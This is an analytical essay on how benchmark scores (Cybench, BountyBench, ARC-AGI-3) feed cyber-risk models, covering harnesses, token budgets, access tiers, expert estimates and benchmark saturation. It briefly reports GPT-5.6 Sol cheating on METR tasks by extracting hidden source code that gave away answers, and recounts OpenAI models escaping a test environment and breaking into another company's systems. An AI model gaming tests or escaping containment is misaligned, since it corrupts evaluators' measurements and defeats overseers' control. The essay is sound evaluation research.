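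The rule allows this because it adds ranks as if they were amounts of difficulty. Task 41 is harder than task 1, but not necessarily 41 times as hard. A rule that only counted solved tasks would have avoided this assumption and put o3 at level 5, but it would have ignored that three of the five tasks were hard. Neither rule is obviously right, and for the AI-generated estimates, the choice between them determines whether the evidence is Paddle or Agentscope.

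Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the AI fails some tasks below its assigned level and solves some above it. The mismatch is large for o3, which solved only two of the first fourteen tasks. An expert told to imagine an AI that handles all fourteen may picture a dependable assistant for simple work, but o3 missed most of the easy flaws and occasionally found a hard one. That performance might suit an attacker who can search many targets, but not one who needs a particular flaw in a particular company.

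### The Cybench calculation

For Cybench, Murray and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system card, which describes the model and its test results, gives only overall and group scores. Adding ranks would have required a result for each task, so the researchers tried three other methods.

The simplest method uses the overall score. Claude solved 55% of the 37 tasks it was tested on, or about 20. Anthropic had not run the other five of the benchmark's 42 tasks because of problems with its test infrastructure, and Murray and colleagues assumed that Claude would have failed them. That gives 20 out of 42, or about 48%. They then treated Claude as able to solve the 20 tasks with the shortest first solve times. The longest of these, RPGO, took the fastest human team 45 minutes.

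They also tried using only the tasks that Claude could solve consistently. The system card groups tasks by first solve time. Claude solved about 99% of the Easy tasks (under 21 minutes), 50% of the Medium ones (21 to 90 minutes) and 14% of the Hard ones. Counting only the Easy group limits the level to tasks under 21 minutes. The hardest selected task within that limit is Primary Knowledge, which ranks 11th and took the fastest team 11 minutes.

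Finally, they added half of the Medium group's 15 tasks to the Easy tasks, rounding 7.5 down to seven. They assumed that Claude could solve the seven quickest, which brought them back to RPGO. However, Claude could also have reached a 50% success rate by solving every Medium task in about half of its attempts, in which case there would be no reason to draw the line at the seventh.

RPGO isn't one of the ten selected tasks, so the analysts rounded down to the hardest selected task ranked below it. That task is Labyrinth Linguist with AI-generated estimates and Primary Knowledge with human estimates. Labyrinth Linguist is 19th in the ranking based on AI-generated estimates, and the fastest human team took 43 minutes to solve it.

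Murray and colleagues describe the results of the three methods as "almost perfectly consistent". For the human estimates, all three do lead to Primary Knowledge, but any level from 11 to 23 would have done so, because the next task the human experts considered is 24th. For the AI-generated estimates, the Easy tasks alone lead to Primary Knowledge, while the other two methods lead to Labyrinth Linguist, which has a first solve time about four times as long. They chose the harder task. But they also say, in explaining the Easy-only method, that they are interested in tasks the model solves consistently at the first try, and the stricter result, Primary Knowledge, fits that standard better.

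The five tasks that Anthropic didn't run could also have changed the outcome. If Claude had solved four of them, its total would have been 24, and the evidence would have become Partial Tenacity, the 24th task, for both sets of estimates. Elsewhere in their report, Murray and colleagues give Claude's Cybench score as 60%. That is about 25 of 42 tasks, which also leads to Partial Tenacity.

### Human and AI estimators considered different tasks

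Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for the ransomware model. For the other eight risk models, Murray and colleagues relied on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered in the roles of five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. They also had Claude give estimates for the ransomware model to compare its answers with the experts'.

Both groups' estimates are labelled "state of the art", but they are based on different Cybench abilities. With Claude's level at 20, rounding down lowers it by one place on the list of ten tasks and by nine places on the list of five. Any comparison between the groups therefore reflects both their different judgements and the different questions they answered.

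The human experts predicted a larger increase in risk even though they were considering the easier Cybench task, so this mismatch probably doesn't explain the difference. Their estimates generally rose with task difficulty, so a harder task would probably have widened the gap. The mismatch was still avoidable, because both groups could have answered the same question if one of the five human tasks had been close to Claude's level.

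The human estimates for BountyBench are based on a task called LibreChat, named after an open-source chat program. Murray and colleagues rank this task 13th in their worked example, just below o3's level of 14, but 16th in their list of selected tasks, which is above that level.

The likely cause is that the full ranking contains five flaws in LibreChat, at positions 7, 8, 13, 16 and 35. Number 13 lets an attacker crash the program, and number 16 lets them delete files. The list of selected tasks describes the file-deletion flaw, so the experts presumably assessed that one.

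If so, the rounding rule should have led to Agentscope, in 3rd place. The human estimates for the state of the art would then assume a more capable AI than the rule allows. But LibreChat, at 16, is much closer to 14 than Agentscope is, so the apparent mistake may have produced a better approximation than the rule would have. The rule works badly here because the human experts considered no task between 3 and 16.

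### Some AI use in the baseline years

The baseline, too, is an estimate. For the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues start with about 700 affiliates, criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others. They assume that 200 of these are groups of about ten people. They narrow the 200 to about ten groups that attack companies of the right size, both steal and encrypt data, and break in through software flaws. Each group makes an estimated 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of them succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. Multiplying these figures gives losses of about $102 million a year.

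Several of these numbers are rough. Murray and colleagues had little data on failed attacks, so they estimated the number of attempts per year in three ways. They got 150 from the group's working capacity, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the number of payouts needed to keep a group motivated. They settled on 200 because they had the most confidence in the capacity estimate, and gave a range of 75 to 500.

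They define the baseline as a world in which no AI available to attackers can solve even the easiest benchmark task in their risk models. As evidence that their data come close to such a world, they note that OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only 5% of BountyBench in February 2025.

These scores are low but don't meet the definition. Under the overall-score method used for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o's score of 12.5% on 42 tasks corresponds to the fifth task, Flag Command, which is the third easiest of the ten selected Cybench tasks. By the report's own measure, GPT-4o was already above the baseline in May 2024.

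Some of the ransomware data are more recent than that. The estimates of ransom payments and recovery costs draw heavily on a survey that the security company Sophos published in 2025, and some of the attack counts come from the first months of that year.

The baseline could still be sound if criminals were slow to adopt AI or gained little from it. Murray and colleagues believe adoption was not yet widespread, which is plausible, but benchmark scores can't show what criminals were doing. Any losses that AI had already caused in the data would make its contribution look smaller than it was. If AI had already raised those losses by 10%, an AI that doubled the true no-AI risk would appear to raise it by a factor of only about 1.8.

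### One reference date for two systems

Murray and colleagues date the state of the art in three ways. It is the best AI "at the time of writing" in the description of their method, and the best at the time of the experiments in the summary. A footnote gives a more specific date, October 2025, the month of their latest simulations. This is the best date to cite, about two months before publication.

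Even a date of October 2025 doesn't fit both halves of the reference level. The BountyBench result comes from OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, while the Cybench scores come from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September. The estimates therefore describe an attacker whose AI combines the skills of two different models. The testing also differed, since o3 had three attempts at each task and the Claude scores are for one attempt.

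The cause was that the BountyBench leaderboard had no scores for newer models when Murray and colleagues wrote the report, which they say probably led them to underestimate the state of the art. The Cybench leaderboard was also out of date, with OpenAI's o3-mini in first place at 22.5%, but for that benchmark they could use Anthropic's system card. If they had relied on the leaderboard, the overall-score method would have given level 9, and the evidence for the AI-generated estimates would have been Flag Command, in 5th place, instead of Labyrinth Linguist, in 19th. How far newer scores would have moved the BountyBench level is unknown.

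Murray and colleagues say they may run the benchmarks themselves in future. They could then test one model on every task of both benchmarks, on a known date and with the same number of attempts. They would no longer have to guess how the model would have done on tasks a developer skipped, and they could repeat the tests when a better model appeared.

Different AI models solve tasks in different orders, so even with complete results from new tests, the analysts would have to turn a scattered set of successes into one position on each list. But for the ransomware model, they also plot total risk against the hardest task solved on each benchmark, so a reader who thinks Agentscope or LibreChat describes the best AI of October 2025 better than Paddle does can look up the risk at that task instead.

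## How test conditions and access change what counts as state of the art

Murray and colleagues had to set their reference level using scores that other organisations had published. Testers choose the software that connects a model to the test, the rules for marking its answers and how much computing to pay for. These choices affect the score, so two assessors who test the same model on the same day can record different levels. They may also disagree about which model to test, because the people whose misuse they are assessing often can't use the most capable one.

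### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. A player must explore each game to work out its goal, then reach it, and scores more for using fewer actions. Humans can solve all of the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two versions of its harness, the software that shows the model each turn and passes back its moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

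The two versions differ in what information the model can retain. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's private reasoning between turns and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

ARC Prize repeated both tests at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

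| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting greatly affected scores with the Standard harness but hardly affected them with the Provider Adapter. An assessor who tested only at low effort with the Standard harness would have recorded less than a fifth of the score that the Provider Adapter gave at that setting. Higher spending doesn't explain the gap, since the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 and the run that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000.

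Mixing the two harnesses can exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. On the same harness, the gain was about 55 percentage points rather than 92, so roughly 40% of the apparent jump came from changing the harness.

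OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rises from 13.3% to 38.3% when it keeps its reasoning and condenses its history. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its argument is good. Its own products use these settings, so the higher score gives a better idea of what customers can do with the model. ARC Prize kept the Standard harness because it compares different companies' models under the same conditions. It now publishes both results with labels.

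The choice of harness affects whether the benchmark is saturated. A better model could hardly improve on a score of 99.9%, but under the Standard harness there are still 37 points to gain.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Assessors can also disagree about what counts as a success. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon using a set of software tasks. A 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated on the tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

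METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not published |

Counting cheating as failure gives Sol no credit for tasks it might have been able to do honestly, while counting it as success gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting range extends up to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

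The best rule for scoring a stolen answer depends on the risk being assessed. An assessor who wants to know whether AI can take over software engineering has good reason to mark the answer as a failure. But the theft is evidence of a relevant skill if the assessor is worried about AI getting around restrictions.

The marking rule also affects which model leads. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a result of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A result of over 270 hours would put it far ahead of Opus 4.6.

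METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement is reasonable, but it is not evidence that the trend has continued, because METR assumed the trend in making it.

### How long testers let a model work

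The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how results on its cyber tests change with the number of tokens it allows. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, so capping them limits how much work a model can do during a test.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, at the current frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increases the time horizon from roughly 2 to 14 hours. These horizons are for an 80% success rate, so they aren't directly comparable with METR's figures for Sol. Newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones, so the budget also affects the measured gap between models and the apparent speed of progress.

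A small token budget runs out on the longest tasks first. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes joint work with the security company Irregular, reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI also runs a simulated attack on a corporate network, called "The Last Ones", which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested finished the simulation with a budget below 30 million tokens. Extra computing can therefore raise a cyber agent's score, but each further gain takes more of it. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

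AISI still uses a budget of 2.5 million tokens for its regular series of time horizons. A constant budget makes results comparable over time, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that without the cap, recent models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated. When it was published, the longest task in the series took an expert 12 hours. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, its 14-hour estimate is longer than any task in the test and is therefore only rough.

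If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound on its capability. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on two network simulations and finds no plateau. A flat curve is harder to interpret. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that an apparent plateau may come from the test's limit on turns or time, even if the model could have progressed further. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, the plateau does seem real, since every model that AISI tested levelled off within its usual budget.

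A company's choice of token budget can determine whether a model falls above or below its fixed capability threshold. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million.

### Four frontiers

Assessors who agree on all the test conditions still have to choose a model. At any time there are at least four candidates for the best AI system, each available to different people:

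| Frontier | Who can use it | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | The developer's own staff | Models OpenAI was testing in July |
| Restricted | Organisations the developer selects | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Public | Any customer, subject to safeguards | GPT-5.5 |
| Open-weight | Anyone who downloads it | GLM-5.2 |

An internal model can cause harm even if no outsider can use it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts how OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. An assessment of accidents during development therefore has to use the most capable internal models as its reference level, whereas an assessment of ordinary crime usually shouldn't.

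Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but, as Airbus Protect (2026) explains, released it only to a limited group of defensive partners under an initiative called Project Glasswing. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The state of the art therefore rose that month for companies in Project Glasswing, but not for criminal groups without access to the model.

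The name "Mythos Preview" also covers more than one level of capability. AISI later tested a newer version, which completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that some comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. The version that Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger.

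OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and it also completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. That brought the public frontier close to AISI's first result for Mythos Preview in about two weeks. However, ordinary customers may not get the capability that testers measure. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed several models together. They tested the American closed models without the system-level safeguards that the public versions keep, to measure the most those models could do (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

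Restricted access also gave some defenders a better AI than most attackers had. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious software flaws in April than in its 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. It cautions that heavy spending may explain part of the rise, since Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in usage credits. Even so, a risk model with a single "state of the art" can't represent a period in which attackers and defenders use different systems.

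### How far open-weight models lag behind

An attacker without access to a restricted model can wait for an open-weight model with the same capabilities. Epoch AI measures this delay with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between 1 January and 28 May 2026.

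Epoch AI calculated the lag for each day by taking the best open-weight model available and finding the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better, so a statistical tie counted as catching up. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, shows the effect of this choice. It scored 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap widely, so the models could count as level under the more lenient test but not under the stricter one.

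Both estimates may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers focus more on the public tests. Epoch AI also can't include closed models that have too few public results, and companies don't always release their best models.

Cyber capability may follow a different schedule from general capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that these models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well on AISI's narrower tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from that February, but only as well on the network simulations as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare, because a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model or monitor everyone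 who uses it.

An average lag doesn't predict how long it will take to match a sudden advance like Mythos Preview. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and planned to publish its weights later that month. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 completed the 32-step test "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But on average it reached only step 17, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview in AISI's first evaluation and 28.5 for the leading American models by July. An analyst who needs to know when a rare success became possible would record that three-month lag, but one who needs to know when reliable attacks became possible would conclude that Kimi K3 had not yet caught up.

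### Including the probability of access

Murray and colleagues left the probability of access out of their models, so every attacker in those models has full use of the best AI. An analyst who adds this probability has to apply it only to the increase in damage from AI. In the invented example with three levels of AI, expected damage is $10 million a year without AI and $18.5 million with the current best AI. If only 30% of attackers can get that AI, expected damage is $10 million + 0.3 × $8.5 million, or about $12.6 million. Multiplying the full $18.5 million by 30% would give about $5.6 million, which is less than the damage without any AI, because it leaves out attacks by the other 70%.

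That calculation still assumes that attackers who can't get the best AI use none at all, when many would use an older or open-weight model. Now suppose the developer restricts access to the successor, which would bring expected damage to $32.4 million if every attacker had it. If 10% of attackers have the successor, 60% have its predecessor and 30% have no useful AI, the expected damage is:

0.1 × $32.4m + 0.6 × $18.5m + 0.3 × $10m ≈ $17.3m

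Murray and colleagues' network accepts such mixtures, but a simple average can mislead because well-organised groups may be more likely to obtain a restricted model and may also cause more damage per attack. The 10% of attackers with the successor could then account for much more than 10% of the damage. CSIS recommends assessing capability for a specified actor, given the money, expertise and equipment that the actor already has. An analyst could likewise estimate access separately for amateurs, criminal groups and states.

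The probability also changes over time, and may be low while access to a model is restricted but rise sharply when somebody publishes the weights of an equivalent model. Safeguards would do little to limit this rise, since AISI reports that they barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. A risk estimate discounted for limited access can therefore become too low even if frontier capabilities do not advance.

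### Testing at maximum or typical effort

The main argument for testing a model at maximum effort is that the result sets an upper limit on what people could do with it. If skilled testers with good tools, a large budget and no safeguards can't get a model to do something dangerous, ordinary users probably can't either. This matters most before an open-weight release, which the developer can't reverse. Computing also gets cheaper, so a small group may later be able to run tests that only a government would pay for today.

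Testers rarely know that they have reached a model's maximum performance. AISI expected scores on its network simulations to keep rising beyond 100 million tokens. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored slightly higher at "high" effort than at "max". A success under these conditions proves that the model can do the task, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because a larger budget or a better harness might have changed the result.

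Testing at typical effort is better for estimating expected damage because it reflects likely use. Most attackers don't have the budget or expertise of a government laboratory, so an analyst who assumes they can all match a maximum-effort score will overestimate the harm. But typical effort is hard to determine, especially for criminals, and standardised tests don't establish it. AISI chose 2.5 million tokens to keep its results comparable, not to imitate attackers, and Sol did worse with ARC Prize's Standard harness than with the settings OpenAI uses in its products.

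A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release should give more weight to maximum-effort tests, while an analyst estimating annual losses should use the range of effort expected from real attackers. Both could use the same data if testers published scores at several budgets, as AISI recommends. AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve harder tasks.

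Some comparisons depend less on the token limit than others. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task and used a larger set of narrow cyber tasks, the open-weight models it tested still matched the same closed models. Its estimate of their lag on those tasks didn't change, even though a higher limit can greatly increase a single model's measured capability.

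## Expert risk estimates tied to a capability level, and what happened when it was passed

To turn a benchmark score into a risk estimate, someone has to judge what attackers could do with an AI that achieves it. Murray and colleagues collected such judgements in 2025 for their nine models of cyberattack. By the spring of 2026, newer AI models had passed the level that Murray and colleagues called the state of the art. On one of the two benchmarks, the newer models had also reached, or very nearly reached, the level meant to represent a hypothetical future system.

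### Nine experts and one ransomware model

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. The nine answered the questions alone, met online to discuss their figures and reasons, and then answered again alone. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, led the discussion. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000 for one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. The researchers therefore used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of the experts for the other eight scenarios.

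Some experts pointed to obstacles that a more capable AI would not remove. LockBit, which supplies ransomware to other criminals, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, however skilled they were. Others expected newcomers to adapt old ransomware whose code is public instead of seeking a partnership, although an unknown group may struggle to make its threats credible. The experts also disagreed about how many attacks each group would make. AI could save a lot of time on finding flaws and writing code to exploit them, but a group that attacks more often is more likely to attract attention.

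The experts generally agreed that an AI limited to the easier BountyBench tasks would hardly help anyone break into a company. The harder tasks involve flaws that can let an intruder in, so an AI that could do those might bring the chance of a successful break-in close to 100%. As task difficulty rose, the experts' estimates of that chance stayed flat at first, jumped, and then levelled off. An analyst who extrapolated from the first few tasks would have badly underestimated the rest.

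Not all the answers were careful. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every task. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group average gave wider ranges, as people who know they are outliers perhaps should. The correlation averaged only 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some outliers were no less sure than the other experts.

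Each expert's answers supply about a ninth of the simulated outcomes, so one person can change the result. If eight experts' answers implied the same total loss and the ninth's implied ten times as much, the average would be double the total implied by the other eight.

### Why the experts became less certain

The human estimates of total risk became more spread out as the assumed AI became more capable, with more weight on very high losses. The experts had direct evidence of what the AI of 2025 could do, but nobody had seen an AI that solved both benchmarks. For the saturated level, they therefore had to predict both what such a system would be like and what criminals would do with it.

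As task difficulty increased, experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, but their disagreement about probabilities didn't grow. Murray and colleagues note that a probability can't exceed 100%, which leaves less room to disagree near that limit. Suppose two experts start from a 60% chance of breaking in. If one raises it to 80% and the other to 100%, their answers differ by a factor of only 1.25. The number of attackers has no such limit, so one expert could predict twice as many and the other twenty times as many.

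A few very high outcomes raised the average of the human estimates above the middle half of the simulated results. The average is the right figure for expected losses, which include rare disasters, but it poorly represents a typical year.

The AI-simulated experts showed no such pattern. Their uncertainty was similar at all three levels of capability and smallest at the state of the art. It seems unlikely that anyone could know the effects of an unseen AI as well as those of a current one. The ranges for saturated AI in the eight scenarios without human experts are therefore probably too narrow.

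### Higher risk in seven of nine scenarios

Expected annual losses at the state-of-the-art level exceeded the no-AI baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and rose again when Murray and colleagues moved from that level to saturated AI. Phishing by amateurs had the largest relative increase at the state of the art. Claude's explanations cited AI's ability to write personalised emails and gather information about their recipients.

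The reasons for the increase varied. In a scenario where criminals buy stolen passwords and use them to take data, AI led to more attacks but didn't improve their chance of success. Across all nine scenarios, the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important factor. In its explanations, Claude cited the risk of police detection and a shortage of infrastructure, neither of which depends much on the attacker's technical ability.

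A scenario about large electricity companies shows that a risk estimate can depend heavily on one missing skill. In its explanations, Claude said that current AI could not yet give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits, but that an AI that had saturated the benchmarks could probably exploit real systems. A government that looked only at the estimate for current AI might conclude that the danger was modest, even though most of the expected increase in risk came just beyond that level of capability.

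The human estimates for the ransomware scenario also suggest that defenders' priorities should change as AI improves. In these estimates, attackers without AI had more trouble gaining higher privileges than moving between machines, but with state-of-the-art AI, moving between machines became the harder step. Breaking in was the second-largest obstacle at both of those levels, but it became relatively less important with saturated AI. An organisation that planned its defences around an outdated reference level may therefore have the wrong priorities as well as the wrong estimate of total risk.

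### Two scenarios in which AI appeared to reduce the risk

Expected losses fell at the state-of-the-art level in two scenarios: ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by a leading state's top cyber unit. Murray and colleagues give two explanations, one about attackers and one about statistics.

Claude assumed that AI tools would sometimes slow attackers down or mislead them. Small losses of this kind multiply. If the number of attackers, their attempts, their success rate and the damage per success each fall by 10%, the expected total falls by about 34%. But Claude acknowledged that a leading state's cyber unit could probably limit the problem. Such a unit could stop using a tool that made its work worse, so Claude's answers are weak evidence of a lasting benefit to its targets.

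The statistical explanation is that Claude often gave a narrower and more symmetrical range than the one in the baseline. For quantities, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose average is:

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

In an invented example, the baseline damage per attack has a lowest value of $0.1 million, a most likely value of $1 million and a highest value of $13 million, which gives an average of $2.85 million. An estimator then says AI would raise the most likely damage to $1.2 million, but gives a range of only $0.5 million to $2.1 million. Because this range leaves out the most expensive attacks, the average drops to about $1.23 million. The calculated risk falls by more than half even though the estimator thinks AI makes a typical attack worse.

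This effect could also have made the increases in other scenarios look too small. A fairer comparison would have kept the baseline's uncertainty unless the estimator gave a reason why AI would reduce it.

### Why the human estimates were higher

In the ransomware scenario for smaller companies, the human and simulated experts' probabilities differed by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human experts'.

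These differences grow when the model multiplies the factors together. If the simulated experts give half the human figure for each of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, their total is an eighth of the human one. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk from AI at both levels, in some cases more than ten times as large as those the simulated experts predicted.

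The same researchers had found in earlier experiments that simulated experts resembled the more cautious human experts. If the typical human expert is closer to the truth, the other eight scenarios understate the risk. But human experts could agree and still be wrong, and Murray and colleagues had not yet compared either set of estimates with records of real attacks.

They call the results illustrative and warn against basing decisions directly on them without further validation. They think the numbers are more useful for relative judgements, such as which risks to deal with first. That seems right within one scenario, where the same people answered comparable questions. Rankings across scenarios are less reliable because the narrow ranges affected some scenarios more than others.

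### Cybench scores from 2024 to 2026

When Murray and colleagues chose Cybench, a benchmark built from security competitions, AI models scored far below its maximum. The scores below show how quickly that gap closed.

| Model | Date | Score | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12.5% | Share of tasks solved |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 20% | Share of tasks solved |
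| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 55% | 37 tasks, one attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 100% | Tasks solved at least once in 30 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100% | 35 tasks, solved on every attempt |

The last two rows use different measures of success. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 states that the company reports its cyber results as pass@30, and the website AI World gives the model's pass@30 score on Cybench as roughly 100%. A model with only a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has about a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 30 attempts, so this score doesn't show that Opus 4.6 met Murray and colleagues' single-attempt standard.

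Mythos Preview did reach this level of reliability on the tasks that Anthropic ran. Huang reports in a newsletter on AI agents that the model solved all 35 challenges in every trial. Published summaries disagree about whether Opus 4.6 had already solved them all on the first attempt. If it had, an AI reached this level four months after October 2025, the reference date of the cyber report. If not, it took six months.

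Murray and colleagues rank 42 Cybench tasks, but Anthropic's version has only 35. Their rule of counting tasks that Anthropic did not run as failures would place Mythos Preview at 35. The network would then use the 35th task, EzMaze, with the AI-generated estimates and the 34th, Shuffled AES, with the human ones. Both are slightly below the 38th task, Randsubware, which represents saturation.

Mythos Preview would need to solve only three of the seven missing tasks to reach 38, and it very probably could, since it failed none of the tasks it was given. So by April 2026 there was a model that matched, on Cybench, the scenario Murray and colleagues had offered as a possible future, although only selected organisations could use it.

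### No level above the top

Randsubware is the hardest Cybench task in the risk models, so any AI that can solve it receives the same Cybench input, however good it is at attacking computers. This matters because the models that saturate Cybench differ noticeably in capability.

Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 failed many of the hardest cyber tasks it tried. Mythos Preview was much more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a striking leap in scores on many benchmarks, and AI World mentions reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws in real software, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. A risk model based only on Cybench scores could treat Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview as equal or nearly equal.

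The same problem affected comparisons between companies. According to Epoch AI, many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to saturated and hardly showed Mythos Preview's lead in developing exploits. Newer tests with harder tasks, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, made that lead visible. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that both models also saturated the UK AI Security Institute's test suite, which left wide uncertainty about how far their abilities extended.

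If greater capability means greater risk and defences stay the same, the estimate for saturated AI still gives a minimum for the risk from any AI that exceeds that level. But it doesn't give a maximum, which a company needs to show that a new model is safe enough.

Anthropic faced this problem with a different risk when it assessed whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models because they fell short on a set of AI research tasks, but Opus 4.6 passed the thresholds on most of them. In one task, it used an experimental set of tools to make a piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic had equated a 300-fold gain with 40 hours of an expert's work. It concluded that the tasks could no longer rule anything out and stopped using them.

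Anthropic then relied more on the opinions of its staff. It asked 16 technical employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to its tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said the model could already do so. When Anthropic followed up with the five who had not answered "unlikely", each either turned out to have had an easier or different standard in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic judged that the model was below the threshold but called its case for this more tenuous than for any previous model.

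Staff can notice weaknesses that a short test misses, and these employees reported that Opus 4.6 had trouble changing its plans and keeping track of large codebases. But Anthropic describes asking follow-up questions only of the five who thought the model was at or near the threshold. Asking the other eleven to defend their answers might have moved the result the other way. Without a test that the model could fail, readers outside the company have little evidence for checking Anthropic's judgement.

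Murray and colleagues' selection rules require benchmarks with tasks beyond current AI, so they would have to add a harder benchmark to their risk models. They couldn't reuse the old estimates, because an expert's estimate for an AI that can solve Randsubware doesn't show what the same expert would estimate for one that can take over a whole network. Each harder benchmark would need new estimates, and collecting the first ones took eight weeks for a single scenario.

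### BountyBench and the other half of the reference level

The cyber report uses two benchmarks to describe AI capability, so saturating Cybench moves the risk models only part of the way to their highest level. The risk models still had only the o3 result for BountyBench.

Newer models would almost certainly do better than o3 on BountyBench, but that doesn't mean any of them had saturated it. Anthropic's cyber tests for Opus 4.6 include Cybench, CyberGym and the company's own challenges, but no section on BountyBench. Huang quotes Anthropic as saying that Mythos Preview saturated "nearly all" of its internal and known external tests, which is too general to replace a BountyBench score.

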